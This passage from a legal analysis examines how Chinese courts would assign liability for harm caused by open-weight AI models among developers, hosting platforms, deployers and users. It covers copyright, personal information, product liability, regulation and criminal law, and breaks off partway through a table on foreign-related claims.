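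A later developer also needs to check which uses of its data are permitted. In Yin's case, the company that commissioned the recordings owned the copyright in them and gave the software company the audio for AI use. The Beijing Internet Court held that copyright in the recordings did not include the right to let others imitate Yin's voice, and it ordered both companies to pay damages. A developer who fine-tunes an open voice model on purchased recordings should therefore obtain the speaker's consent as well as the recording company's.

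These cases are about people who used protected material without permission, so they give less guidance on the company that fine-tuned the Hangzhou laboratory's model on questions about renting a flat. That company may have had every right to use its data and still have made the model worse at telling fact from invention. The special relief for open-source developers may not cover such a company, so it should be ready to show that it was not at fault. The best evidence would be a comparison of the model's answers about named people before and after fine-tuning, published with the new version. The company should also pass on the laboratory's original warnings.

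### When is a hosting site liable?

The platforms in the Ultraman and Medusa cases both let users train and publish adapters, but only one of them won. The parties to the Ultraman case, heard in Hangzhou, were Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development and Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, according to CMS. Shuimu's platform, whose name Mondaq translates as Tentacle AI, let users download, share and further train models. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes how a user could upload pictures of Ultraman, choose a base model, adjust the settings and publish the resulting adapter with sample pictures.

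Shuimu also displayed users' AI pictures of Ultraman on its homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. A company that runs a section for famous characters cannot easily argue that it did not know users were copying them. The courts held Shuimu liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. Hogan Lovells adds that the court considered that the platform had acted for commercial gain.

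Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) compares the two rulings. In Hangzhou, the platform should have known about the infringing adapters and took no effective steps to prevent them. In Shanghai, the platform had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. According to the OECD entry, it had also met its duty to take down infringing material.

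The Opinions would probably not change either result. Under the article on copyright, judges consider the type of service, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, what measures it took and what it earned. Those factors closely match the courts' reasons in both cases. The open-source provision would have added little, because Shuimu promoted and made money from adapters on its own service, quite unlike a supplier that charges nothing and has no control.

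Two other cases from the Beijing Internet Court's collection suggest when a platform is liable for content its users upload or create. In the first, a former employee of a company that had helped create two virtual performers sold 3D models of the performers through a model-sharing site. The court considered the site's type of service, how much it interfered with the content, whether it profited directly, and how well known the characters and the listings were. It held the seller liable but not the site. In the second, the court held an app company liable when users created AI companions based on a celebrity surnamed He. The company had sorted and recommended these characters and set up a system for users to train them with pictures and "sweet talk", so it had helped to create the content and could not claim to be a neutral technical service.

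A site that stores user-made adapters and removes them after a complaint is fairly safe from liability. Its risk rises if it recommends a particular adapter, takes a share of the sales or designs its service around copying real people and famous characters. Profit alone may not make the site liable, but it makes it harder for the site to justify not checking the adapters more closely.

### Is a model repository an open-source provider?

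A general model repository differs somewhat from an image platform because many visitors download models and run them elsewhere. China's largest is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation launched in 2022. In *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (2026), ModelScope describes itself as open, neutral and non-profit, and reports having more than 170,000 models and 25 million users.

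A repository that hosts open models could argue that it is an open-source "provider" and ask for relief under the open-source provision. The court lists providers separately from developers, so a provider need not have written the software. The drafters' reasons for lenience also fit a repository, because it gives files away and cannot see how people use them after downloading.

The factors the court wants judges to examine weaken the argument. The uploader chooses the licence, tests the model and knows its risks. The code-module exemption depends on a public explanation of those risks, and a repository cannot investigate 170,000 models itself. It could strengthen its claim to the exemption by asking every uploader to complete a model card before publishing, but it would still be relying on what uploaders told it.

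A repository should count as an open-source provider for what it publishes under its own name, such as a free program for downloading models. The Civil Code's platform rules are a better fit for files that other people upload. Even if a court treated the repository as an open-source provider for those files too, the repository would still have to respond to notices under Article 1195 of the Code, which the Opinions cannot override. Article 7 would not normally apply, since a site that only stores files does not generate anything.

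A repository's duty after a notice should depend on the file. If an actress reports an adapter that exists to produce pictures of her, removing it is the obvious response. If the landlord reports the Hangzhou laboratory's general model because of one invented conviction, deleting it would take a mostly harmless tool away from thousands of users and would not change the estate agents' chatbot. The repository could reasonably forward the complaint to the laboratory instead and tell the landlord to notify the estate agents.

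But a repository that lets visitors try a model on its own computers is offering a generative AI service, and if the model invents a conviction there, the landlord can send the repository a notice under Article 7. ModelScope also gives users free computing time, which is harder to classify. A user who rents or borrows a processor and installs a model on it is probably running the model themselves, while a visitor who types a question into a ready-made chat box is using the site's service.

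## How would a court divide one loss among the developer, the deployer and the user?

When someone uses a service built on an open model to cause harm, the injured person may have claims against the user, the company running the service and the model's developer. The Supreme People's Court gave no formula for dividing the loss in open-source cases, so judges would have to use the Civil Code's general rules on multiple wrongdoers. Under these rules, defendants are either jointly liable or liable only for their own shares.

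### Joint liability and proportionate shares

Suppose two people cause a loss of 10,000 yuan, and a court considers one 80% responsible and the other 20%. If they are jointly liable, the injured person can collect the whole 10,000 yuan from either. Under Article 178 of the Civil Code, whoever pays more than their share can then recover the excess from the other, in a claim called recourse.

If each party owes only a proportionate share, the injured person must collect 8,000 yuan from one and 2,000 yuan from the other. Neither party needs recourse against the other because neither pays the other's share.

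The choice between joint liability and proportionate shares matters most when one wrongdoer has disappeared or has no money. Under joint liability the other wrongdoer must cover the unpaid share, while under proportionate shares the injured person loses it. Zhang Pinghua (2026), in *多数人侵权责任的规范困境与出路*, notes that joint liability protects injured people so well that comparative lawyers have nicknamed it the "lord" of the law. Zhang also warns that judges with a paternal wish to help tend to overuse it.

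Under Article 178, joint liability arises only from a statute or an agreement between the parties, so a judge cannot impose it merely because it seems fairer. According to Zhang Dingjun's *连带债务发生明定主义之反思* (2023), most Chinese commentaries read a parallel provision, Article 518, as requiring either the statute or the agreement to be explicit. Zhang considers this too rigid and would have courts ask whether the conditions for a joint debt are present. But on the prevailing view, an injured person who wants the whole sum from a developer has to find a specific article that makes the developer jointly liable.

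### Which rule fits which case?

The table summarises the main candidates, which are all in the National People's Congress' *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2020).

| Article | What happened | Who pays | Open-model example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1168 | People committed a wrong together | All, jointly | A developer and a website plan a service for copying singers without consent |
| 1169 | One person incited or helped another | Both, jointly | A developer teaches users to copy a particular singer |
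| 1171 | People acted separately, and each act was enough to cause the whole harm | All, jointly | Two users publish separate fakes, and either fake would have cost the singer the same contract |
| 1172 | People acted separately, and their acts combined to cause the harm | Each pays a share, or equal shares if the court cannot determine them | A developer carelessly hides a flaw and a user exploits it |
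| 1195 | A service provider failed to act promptly after a notice | Provider and user, jointly, for the harm added after the notice | A website keeps offering a cloned voice after the singer complains |

Article 1168 will rarely apply to an open release, because the developer usually has no contact with the people who download the model and so makes no plan with them. It is more likely to apply if a developer helps a customer set up a service and both know that it will copy people without their consent.

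Article 1169 is harder to limit, because a free model helps, in the everyday sense, everyone who uses it, including fraudsters. If that kind of help were enough, developers would be jointly liable for almost everything their users did, and the open-source provision would achieve very little. A court should require that the developer knew about the infringing use and encouraged or supported it. The Hangzhou courts asked only whether the platform in the Ultraman case should have known about the infringement. But that platform hosted and promoted its users' work, whereas a developer may have no further contact with its model after release.

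Article 1171 should not normally apply to developers, because a published model harms nobody until someone uses it, so releasing it is never enough on its own to cause the whole harm.

Article 1172 best fits a careless developer. The Supreme People's Court expressly chose this article for cars with driver assistance, as 安 reports in *读懂最高法新规* (2026). When a car defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash, the injured person can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Shen Weixing described this to 央视新闻 as people and machines sharing responsibility. The open-source provision does not mention Article 1172, but the situation is similar because one party supplies something flawed and another misuses it. Fang Jianzhong also expects AI developers, operators and users each to be liable according to their technical control and fault.

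The rule on equal shares could be expensive for a developer. If a court found a developer, a website and a user at fault but could not determine their shares, each would owe a third, even if the developer had been only slightly careless. The court should seldom need the rule when the user acted deliberately, because the difference in blame is obvious. Even so, a developer that denies any fault should also bring evidence of how little it contributed.

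Open models could also raise a problem under Article 1170, which makes several people jointly liable when they all endanger others and the injured person cannot identify who did the harm. For example, two websites may run identical copies of a voice model, so that nobody can tell which one produced a fake recording. But running a lawful voice service is not dangerous in itself, so a court would probably need to find that both websites lacked basic safeguards.

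### An illustration with a loss of 100,000 yuan

The facts and percentages in this example are invented. A developer publishes a voice-cloning model free of charge, and a website runs it as a service. A user uploads a recording of an audiobook narrator, copies her voice without her consent and sells audiobooks in that voice. Publishers stop hiring the narrator, who loses 100,000 yuan. She loses 60,000 of this before she notifies the website and 40,000 afterwards.

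Where the exemption applies in the table, the figures are based on the court accepting the model as a code module, though it is doubtful that a complete model would qualify as one. Full relief under the balancing rule would give the same figures. In the last two versions, the website acts as soon as it receives the notice.

| Version | User owes | Website owes | Developer owes | Narrator receives if the user pays nothing |
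|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption applies, website acts at once | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exemption applies, website ignores the notice | 100,000 | 40,000, jointly with the user | 0 | 40,000 |
| Disclosure missing, developer 10% at fault | 90,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer knowingly promoted the infringing use | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000, jointly with the user | 100,000 |

The joint debts in the table overlap, so the narrator can never collect more than 100,000 yuan in total.

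If the website blocks the narrator's voice on the day she complains, she still loses another 40,000 yuan because the user's existing audiobooks remain on sale elsewhere and the website cannot remove them. The user owes her whole loss, and the website owes nothing as long as it had no earlier reason to suspect the user and was not otherwise careless.

If the website ignores the notice, the user keeps using it to make new audiobooks, which cause the later loss. Under Article 1195, the website becomes jointly liable with the user for 40,000 yuan. The narrator can collect that sum from either of them but must collect the other 60,000 from the user. Cheng Xiao (2024), in *我国侵权法上“相应的责任”的体系解释*, calls a similar arrangement under other articles partial joint liability, in which the injured person can choose between debtors only where their debts overlap.

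Suppose the narrator collects the 40,000 yuan from the website, and the court finds the user 75% responsible for that part of the loss. The website can then recover 30,000 yuan from the user. If the court cannot determine their shares, each bears half, and the website can recover only 20,000 yuan.

The website can also dispute the 40,000 yuan figure, because Article 1195 covers only the additional harm caused by the website's failure to act. If 15,000 yuan of the later loss came from audiobooks that were on sale before the notice, the website is jointly liable for only 25,000 yuan.

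The calculation is less clear when a chatbot invents something without a malicious user, as in the landlord's case. In such cases, the Supreme People's Court made a provider that ignores a notice liable for "the harm caused", without mentioning Article 1195 or limiting the claim to harm after the notice. The landlord could therefore argue that the estate agents must also pay for the loss before the notice. But ignoring a notice cannot cause harm that has already happened, so the landlord should have to prove some other fault to recover that earlier loss.

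### Does losing the exemption make a developer liable?

A developer that fails to explain its module's safety risks loses the code-module exemption, but it is not automatically liable. Ordinary fault liability applies, so the claimant still has to prove that the developer was at fault, that the fault contributed to her loss, and how much she lost. Zhao Jingwu reads the four factors as guidance on whether a developer took reasonable care, which supports this approach. Poor disclosure is evidence of carelessness, but a judge still has to consider the developer's other precautions.

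The narrator will often find causation the hardest thing to prove. Suppose the developer's download page did not warn that the model could be used to clone a voice without consent. The user already knew this, since it was the reason for using the service, and the website knew it because it offered voice cloning. If a warning would have changed nothing, the developer owes nothing, and the figures are the same as if the exemption had applied.

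In the version where the developer is 10% at fault, the developer must have omitted something that affected the outcome. Suppose the model came with a consent check that required the speaker to read a sentence aloud. The developer knew that an edited recording could fool the check but did not publish this. The website relied on the check and would have added its own if it had known about the flaw. The user then got past the check with an edited recording. The developer's failure to disclose the flaw helped cause the loss.

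A court could then apply Article 1172 and order the developer to pay 10,000 yuan and the user 90,000. The 10% is an assumption, not a standard rate. A judge would have to consider how careless the developer was and how much its silence contributed to the loss.

The developer might argue that it owes only 6,000 yuan, or 10% of the loss before the notice, because the website knew from then on that the check had failed. This argument is weak if the website acted at once, since the later loss came from audiobooks that a better check might have prevented. It is much stronger if the website ignored the notice and let the user make new audiobooks.

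The narrator must also prove the amount. Under Article 1182, she can claim either her own loss or what the wrongdoer gained by violating her rights. If she can prove neither and the parties cannot agree on a figure, the court sets one. She might therefore have a good claim even if she cannot show exactly which publishers would have hired her.

Under Article 1172, the developer's carelessness oddly reduces the debt of a user who acted deliberately, from 100,000 yuan to 90,000. Cheng Xiao's approach to other articles would avoid this. Under Article 1193, for example, a client who gives a contractor careless instructions owes an amount that reflects the client's fault. On Cheng's reading, that debt overlaps with the contractor's instead of reducing it. If a court treated the developer this way, the user would still owe 100,000 yuan, and the developer would be jointly liable for 10,000 of it.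 That would be fairer to the narrator if the developer went bankrupt, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 1172, which makes each wrongdoer bear its own share.

### When the developer promoted the infringing use

Suppose the developer publishes a guide to making audiobooks "without paying a narrator", uses this narrator's recordings as the example, and knows she has not agreed. The user follows the guide. The developer has incited and helped the user, so Article 1169 makes the developer jointly liable with the user for the full 100,000 yuan. The exemption would not protect the developer from a claim over its own promotion.

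If the court sets the developer's internal share at 30%, a developer that pays the full 100,000 yuan can recover 70,000 from the user. That right is worthless if the user has no money, so the developer risks paying 100,000 yuan for knowing promotion, compared with 10,000 for the careless omission.

Incitement is less certain when the developer advertised to the general public. A court could still find it if the developer plainly encouraged people to copy voices without consent and the user acted on that encouragement. It should not matter much that the developer had never heard of this narrator, since the encouragement applied to anyone's voice. But a slogan such as "clone any voice" does not show that the developer wanted people to do so without consent, particularly if its demonstrations use speakers who agreed.

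### When the user cannot be found or cannot pay

The narrator's chances of compensation then depend on how badly the other parties behaved. If the developer qualifies for the exemption and the website acts at once, she receives nothing. The open-source provision is not the only cause, because she would also receive nothing if the website had rented access to a closed model from a careful company. Fault liability leaves a loss with the injured person whenever the only person at fault cannot pay.

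The website may be able to help her find the user. China's rules on deepfake services require providers to verify their users' identities, for instance through a phone number. If the website refuses to hand over its records, the narrator can ask the court to collect or preserve them. Sun Haoliang explains that courts can do this when a party cannot obtain evidence for objective reasons.

Her position is much worse if the user ran the model on a home computer, because no website has account records and she has nobody to send an effective notice to. The developer may be the only defendant she can identify, and if the exemption protects the developer, she bears the whole loss.

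According to 安, the drafters say in their commentary that letting injured people sue a car's manufacturer or seller together with its driver helps them get full compensation, especially when the driver has no money and the insurance is too small. Article 1172 limits this benefit. If a driver with no money is 70% responsible for a loss of 100,000 yuan and the manufacturer is 30% responsible, the injured person gets only 30,000 yuan from the manufacturer. Likewise, a careless developer in the narrator's case would pay only its 10,000 yuan.

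Under Article 1172, each party's share depends on its responsibility, not on its ability to pay. The court should therefore assign the developer no larger a share even if the user cannot be found or cannot pay.

The narrator has a better argument if the website knew or should have known what the user was doing, because the red flag rule in Article 1197 then makes the website jointly liable even if she sent no notice. Suppose she had lost only 20,000 yuan when the website displayed the cloned voice on its homepage under her name. The website could be jointly liable for the 80,000 she lost afterwards.

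Chinese law also imposes backup liability on some other businesses. Under Article 1198, if a stranger injures a guest in a hotel, the stranger is liable, but a hotel that neglected its guests' safety bears supplementary liability in proportion to its fault. The hotel can then recover what it paid from the stranger. Such a rule would help the narrator, since the website would have to contribute when the user could not pay. But the article covers hotels, shops, stations and similar places, as well as organisers of public events. Applying it to a website would be a stretch, and even more so to a developer who only published files.

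A judge cannot split the loss out of sympathy either. Under Article 1186, if neither the injured person nor the defendant was at fault, they share the loss only as a statute provides.

When a user cannot pay, Article 519 requires the solvent defendants who are jointly liable with the user to divide the user's share in proportion to their own. Suppose the developer knowingly promoted the infringing use, the website ignored the notice, and the court considers the user 50% responsible for the later 40,000 yuan, the developer 30% and the website 20%. The user's 20,000 yuan would add 12,000 to the developer's share and 8,000 to the website's, bringing them to 24,000 and 16,000. The developer would also bear the earlier 60,000, and the narrator would receive the full 100,000 yuan.

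Notifying the website early is the step most within the narrator's control. If she complains after losing 10,000 yuan and the website does nothing, it can become jointly liable for the other 90,000. If it blocks the voice, she may avoid much of that loss. Waiting could also reduce her compensation, because Article 1173 lets a court lower it when the injured person's own fault made the harm worse.

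## Which claims against an open-model developer remain?

The code-module exemption covers only harm that others do with a module, so a supplier can still be liable for its own conduct, such as copying a novel to train a model. A bank that paid a developer to install a model can still sue if the installation fails, because the exemption does not affect contracts. Regulators and prosecutors follow their own rules, and statutes that impose no-fault liability still apply.

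### Copyright claims over a model's output

Article 12 of the Opinions covers AI output that infringes copyright. AI generation is not a defense. Judges divide responsibility among developers, providers and users using the factors compared earlier with the Ultraman and Medusa rulings, such as the source of the training data, the measures each party took and what it earned. 安 reports that judges also consider the characteristics of the industry.

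Suppose a writing website runs the Hangzhou laboratory's open model, and a user obtains a chapter that closely follows a published novel. The laboratory chose the training data, which counts against it if the data included the novel. But the laboratory earned nothing from the website and could not have blocked the chapter. The website charged for the service and could have checked the chapter before showing it. The user's share of the blame depends largely on the prompt, and is greater if they asked for the third chapter of a named novel than if they asked for a story about two sisters.

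The novelist could sue the laboratory for helping the website produce the chapter or for copying her book during training. Against the first claim, the laboratory can ask for relief under the open-source provision because the harm came from someone else's use. The code-module exemption does not help against the second claim because the laboratory did the copying itself.

She first has to show basic facts. According to 中国青年报's account of the press conference, Li Jian said these facts include that the AI in question generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to her work. She apparently does not have to show that the training data included her novel, which she could rarely prove.

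Open weights make it easier to test where the chapter came from. The novelist can download the model and repeat the prompt hundreds of times, whereas the operator of a closed model could change the model or block her account. If the website fine-tuned its copy, though, the laboratory can argue that the fine-tuning, not its own training, produced the chapter. Running the same prompt on the original weights would help settle this.

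Sun Haoliang explains that when a party offers AI-generated content as evidence, judges should examine how the prompt was designed, how it affected the output and whether repeated tests give consistent results. If the novelist pasted in two chapters and asked the model to continue, a similar third chapter would be weaker evidence than if she had typed only the title.

### What if the developer published weights but not data?

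A developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about the training data, the training process and how the model runs. Li Jian explained that nobody else can obtain this evidence because AI is complex and opaque. A developer that published only the model's weights has made very little of it public. Where necessary, developers must also support their account with scientific theory.

| Subject of the evidence | What the laboratory could produce | Do the published weights show it? |
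|---|---|---|
| Source of the training data | List of datasets, with licences and download dates | No |
| Training process | Training logs and records of what it filtered out | No |
| How the model runs | Technical description, settings and test results | Partly |
| Scientific theory | Expert explanation of how the model could write a similar chapter without copying the novel | No |

The laboratory gives this evidence to the court rather than the public, and China's Civil Procedure Law keeps evidence containing trade secrets out of public hearings. A list of sources may still be commercially sensitive, especially if the novelist's publisher also licenses books to rival AI companies, so the laboratory should ask the court to restrict who can see the list.

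If the laboratory withholds its records without good reason, the court may assume that they would have hurt its case, as it can with a deployer's chat logs. A laboratory that never kept records cannot withhold them, but it will struggle to prove that its data did not include the novel. Zhao expects records of training data sources to become important in litigation as well as for compliance. An open-model developer needs these records for each published version, because people may still be using one from two years ago.

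A later developer can describe its own fine-tuning data, but it also usually knows no more about the original training than the public does. If the website's version reproduces the novel and the original model does not, the case will probably depend on the later developer's records. If both versions reproduce it, the later developer should ask the court to obtain the laboratory's records.

Good records can also prove that the laboratory copied the novelist's book. The laboratory could still argue that the chapter is not substantially similar, or that the user caused the similarity. It could answer the claim over training itself only by arguing that the copying was lawful.

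### Is training on copyrighted works lawful?

The Supreme People's Court left this undecided because opinions differed widely during the drafting. The novelist can still sue. As 程 points out, judges cannot refuse to decide a case merely because the law has no explicit rule for it. Until there is further guidance, courts will each have to work out an answer from the Copyright Law, and their answers may differ.

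The drafters' commentary, as 安 reports it, describes two camps. Supporters of training would treat it as fair use, which needs no permission, or as no infringement at all. They compare training to human learning and say that it does not interfere with the normal use of a work. They also argue that a model learns from an enormous number of works with widely scattered owners, and that negotiating with each owner would hold back AI development.

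Opponents reply that a model can sometimes reproduce a work from its training data or generate content that competes with that work. They also think a single rule would be too crude, because the kind of training and whether it has a commercial purpose affect how much protection a work deserves. Finally, they argue that training cannot qualify as fair use under the Copyright Law and its accompanying regulations.

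That last argument is the strongest on the current text. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the permitted uses, such as personal study and copying a small amount for classroom teaching or scientific research. It also allows other uses, but only those provided for by laws or administrative regulations. Copying millions of books to build a commercial model does not easily fit any of these. The cost argument is a good reason to change the law, but does not by itself show that the present law permits training.

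A developer could avoid this list by arguing that training does not infringe at all, but would then have to explain why the copies it makes before and during training do not infringe. In an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026) observe that developers load works, analyse them and store them on servers, and think a court may well find that this infringes the right of reproduction. They wrote in April, before the Opinions, but the Supreme People's Court has done nothing since to remove the risk.

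A university that trains a model for research and gives it away can argue that it had no commercial purpose. That argument is weaker for a company whose free model attracts customers to its paid service. Publishing a model also makes an infringement harder to undo, because the developer cannot recall copies of a model trained on a copyrighted novel. A court might therefore put more weight on compensation.

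Developers who collect training data from websites can also face unfair competition claims. 叶 and colleagues warn that mass scraping of a public platform may be unlawful if the result substantially replaces the platform's service or disrupts competition. A recipe site, for instance, might sue over a cooking model trained on its whole collection, even if it does not own the copyright in its users' recipes.

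### Personal information in the training data

Article 6 of the Opinions is more favourable to developers. Under it, training a model on personal information that a person made public, or that someone else lawfully made public, generally does not infringe that person's rights if the developer stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not clearly refused. If the processing has a major effect on the person's rights and interests, the developer must obtain consent as the law requires.

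Sun traces the rule to Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already allowed reasonable use of public personal information. The Supreme People's Court applied it to training and listed what judges should consider in deciding what is reasonable:

- whether the purpose of the processing is necessary and appropriate for what the model does
- the type of information, how sensitive it is and how its use might affect the person
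- the setting in which the person published it and the uses they could reasonably expect.

For example, a physiotherapist who puts her name and qualifications on her clinic's website can expect search engines and customers to use them, and a general language model may learn from the page without harming her. If she writes about her depression in a public support forum, the information is just as easy to collect but far more sensitive, and she wrote it for other patients. A developer building a model that writes product descriptions would have trouble showing that it needed her post. If the model instead rated people's fitness for employment, the effect on her could be serious enough to require consent.

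The developer also has to check that the information became public lawfully. Article 6 does not cover a customer database that was leaked online, or private conversations between a company's chatbot and its users. A developer that wants to train an open model on those conversations needs another legal basis, normally consent.

The court did not explain how a person can refuse. The physiotherapist probably does not know which companies are collecting her page, and she can only write to a developer she has heard of. The developer should leave her out if she writes before training starts, but once the weights are public, it can only exclude her from the next version because it cannot recall the current one. This gives open-model developers a practical reason to remove names, telephone numbers and addresses before training if the model does not need them.

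Article 6 concerns training and does not excuse what a model later reveals. If the published model outputs the physiotherapist's home address, she could argue that the developer was careless in not testing for this before release. If a stalker uses the model to piece together her address from public posts, the stalker violates her privacy under Article 5. In that case, the developer has a better argument for relief from liability because someone else misused the model.

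In a claim under the Personal Information Protection Law, the developer must prove that it was not at fault (Article 69). The open-source provision cannot shift this burden to the injured person. To meet it, the developer would need records of its filters, tests and responses to requests. Regulators can also fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's revenue for serious violations of this law.

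An adjudication committee member said the rules should make both AI companies and courts more careful with people's information, according to 人民法院报's account of the drafting. Judges may therefore read "reasonable scope" more strictly than developers hope.

### Models inside cars and robots

Product liability could be more expensive because it does not require proof of fault. Article 1202 of the Civil Code makes a producer liable when a defect in its product causes harm. The injured person can claim from either the producer or the seller.

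The Opinions define AI products and give guidance on when they are defective. Sun describes these products as AI carried by a physical object. Judges should consider the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has. A kitchen robot that carries boiling water needs to recognise a child more reliably than a robot that folds towels does. If the robot's behaviour changes as it learns in the customer's home, its maker should test for that. A stop button helps the maker's case only if the user could have pressed it in time.

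*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), published before the Opinions, argues that a product need not be tangible and that information produced by AI could sometimes qualify, which would bring some chatbots under product liability. The Supreme People's Court takes a narrower approach, and the Hangzhou court likewise treated a chatbot's output as a service in its ruling on the invented university campus. For now, a developer whose model produces only text faces little risk of liability under Article 1202.

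The developer's liability is less certain when someone builds an open model into a machine. Suppose a manufacturer uses the Hangzhou laboratory's free model in a kitchen robot. The model mistakes a child's arm for a handle, and the robot spills boiling water on the child. Her parents can sue the robot's manufacturer without proving fault. They may also be able to sue the laboratory under Article 1202, but only if it counts as a producer.

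The parents could compare the laboratory to a company that makes brakes for cars. Article 1202 refers to the producer and does not expressly exclude component makers. The Product Quality Law also treats building components as products even though it excludes the finished building, so a part can be a product on its own. The parents could argue that if the model was defective when the laboratory released it, the laboratory made the defective part.

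The laboratory has two good defenses. First, the Product Quality Law defines products as goods processed or manufactured for sale, and the laboratory gave its model away. Second, the court's guidance concerns AI carried by a physical object, and weights have no physical form of their own. The robot is such an object, but the manufacturer made it, chose the model and decided to let the robot handle boiling water.

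These answers should usually protect the developer of a free, general-purpose model from no-fault liability. They are weaker for a company that sells a model designed for driving, adapts it to a particular car and helps test the result, because it is effectively selling a component, though not a physical one. If a court treated an open developer as a producer, the open-source provision would not shield it from liability. The 2024 article treats a special open-source defence to product liability as unnecessary.

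Under the Product Quality Law, producers are not liable if they prove that they never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when it entered circulation, or that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The last defence could matter for AI because developers often discover new kinds of failure after release. The 2024 article would restrict this defence, for example by requiring producers to keep monitoring their products.

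Even if the laboratory is not a producer, the parents can bring an ordinary fault-based claim. They would have to show, for example, that the laboratory knew the model confused hands with handles and said nothing. The laboratory could then ask for relief under the balancing rule.

The manufacturer may also try to recover what it paid the parents. Article 1204 of the Civil Code lets a producer recover from a third party whose fault made the product defective, and gives carriers and warehouse keepers as examples. A careless model developer might count as such a third party. But the manufacturer, unlike the parents, accepted the licence's disclaimer, so it will probably bear the loss unless the developer deliberately hid the problem or was grossly negligent.

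The court's guidance on cars also refers to manufacturers and sellers. *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (每日经济新闻, 2026) describes a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which China's legislature first considered in August 2026. The draft would make the car's manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the self-driving function is on. A mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems takes effect on 1 January 2027. A product that fails a mandatory safety standard is defective under the Product Quality Law, so a car maker that uses an open model must make sure the finished car complies.

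### What regulators require

Administrative rules apply whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Most of them regulate services offered to the public, so a company that only publishes a model has far fewer duties than one that also runs a chatbot.

| Rules | Publishing a model for download | Offering a service to the public in China |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Do not apply if the company offers no such service | Lawful training data and base models, responsibility for content, a complaints channel, and sometimes a security assessment and algorithm filing |
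| Deep synthesis provisions (2022) | May apply to a company that technically supports someone's service | Identity checks, data management, algorithm reviews and labels |
| Labelling measures (2025) | No duty to label what others generate, but a ban on supplying tools for malicious removal of labels | Visible labels where required, and hidden labels in the file's metadata |
| Cybersecurity Law and vulnerability rules | Probably apply to the program code: no malicious programs, and prompt repair and reporting of security flaws | The same, plus protection of the company's network and data |

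The generative AI measures expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering a generative AI service to the public in China. Uploading weights is not obviously such a service, because the person who downloads them has to run the model. A developer that adds a chat box to the download page would be offering one. A company such as DeepSeek, which publishes models and runs its own chatbot, still has to meet the rules on training data for the model behind the chatbot, even if it gives away the same weights.

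These measures may still affect a laboratory they do not cover. A deployer must use base models from lawful sources, so careful customers will ask the laboratory where its training data came from and may choose a competitor if it cannot answer.

The deep synthesis provisions cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, including face-swapping and voice imitation. They also place duties on those who provide technical support for such services, called "technical supporters". Anyone who supplies a model for generating or editing faces or voices must carry out or commission a safety assessment. A company that adapts its voice model for a particular website is plainly a supporter. It is less clear whether a company becomes one merely because a stranger downloads its files, but a developer of voice or face models would be wise to do the assessment anyway. The assessment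 would also be useful evidence of safety measures under the balancing rule.

Under the labelling measures, the estate agents in the rental example would be responsible for labelling their chatbot's answers. The laboratory could help by building labels into its code, though anyone with the weights might remove them. It must not offer a tool for maliciously stripping labels from AI-made pictures. The developer of a general image editor faces much less legal risk than someone who advertises a program for passing off fake photographs as real.

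The Cybersecurity Law's rules on network products are more relevant to code than to weights. If a company finds that its inference library lets attackers steal files, it must repair the flaw and warn users. The 2021 vulnerability rules also require the supplier of a network product to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. A false answer from the model is not a security flaw under these rules. The Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since January 2026, but that article sets out state policy on research, ethics and risk monitoring and gives individual developers no specific new duties.

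A developer that breaks one of these rules is not automatically liable to an injured person, who still has to prove harm and causation. But a judge can treat the breach as evidence of fault and count it against the developer under the balancing rule. A regulator can still fine the developer even if a civil court grants it relief.

### Crime and research

The exemption is not a defence to a criminal charge either. The court tells judges in Article 2 of the Opinions to severely punish anyone who deliberately uses AI to endanger national security, violate citizens' rights or disturb public order. It also tells judges to treat innovative conduct in AI research and applications cautiously, convict only where a statute makes the conduct a crime, and fit the punishment to the offence.

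The drafters added Article 20 because the adjudication committee wanted a firmer message on crime. 人民法院报 gives the example of a driver who turns on driver assistance, defeats the driver-monitoring system with a privately fitted device, and causes a crash. The driver can face prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime, but the maker of the driving software does not commit that offence merely by supplying the software.

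An open-model developer's criminal liability depends mostly on knowledge and purpose. Article 285 of the Criminal Law covers people who supply programs designed specifically for breaking into computer systems, or who supply any program knowing that someone will use it to break in. Article 287-2 covers people who knowingly give technical support to online crime, if the circumstances are serious. A general coding model has many lawful uses, so knowing that someone might misuse it should not be enough for liability. A developer who fine-tunes that model to steal bank passwords and advertises it to fraudsters has a criminal purpose. Releasing it for free with an honest description would not excuse the developer, and the description would help prove that purpose.

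Cases in which the laboratory learns of misuse after release are harder to judge. If police tell the laboratory that a gang is using its model for fraud, it cannot disable the gang's copy. It would be unreasonable to treat the original release as criminal because of something the laboratory learned afterwards. But if the laboratory then helps the gang fix a fault or writes a special version for it, that help could be an offence.

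Sun thinks the instruction on innovative conduct should keep criminal law from interfering improperly with technical experiments. However, the instruction calls for caution and does not give researchers immunity. A researcher who tests an open model's hacking ability on her own computers can argue strongly that her work is legitimate. If she lets the model break into a hospital's network without permission, good intentions may reduce her punishment but do not make the intrusion lawful. Before testing anyone else's system, she should get written permission that specifies which computers the model may attack and when.

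## Does the exemption help when the model is used outside China?

The Supreme People's Court wrote the Opinions for Chinese courts, so a developer can normally rely on the open-source provision only if it is sued in China and the court applies Chinese law. Anyone in the world can download an open model, so many of the people harmed by one will live in countries where the provision has no force.

### Which law would a Chinese court apply?

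When a case has a foreign element, a Chinese judge must first decide which country's law applies. Under China's 2010 statute on foreign-related civil relations (WIPO's English translation), the rule for deciding this depends on the type of wrong.

| Claim | Law that applies |
|---|---|
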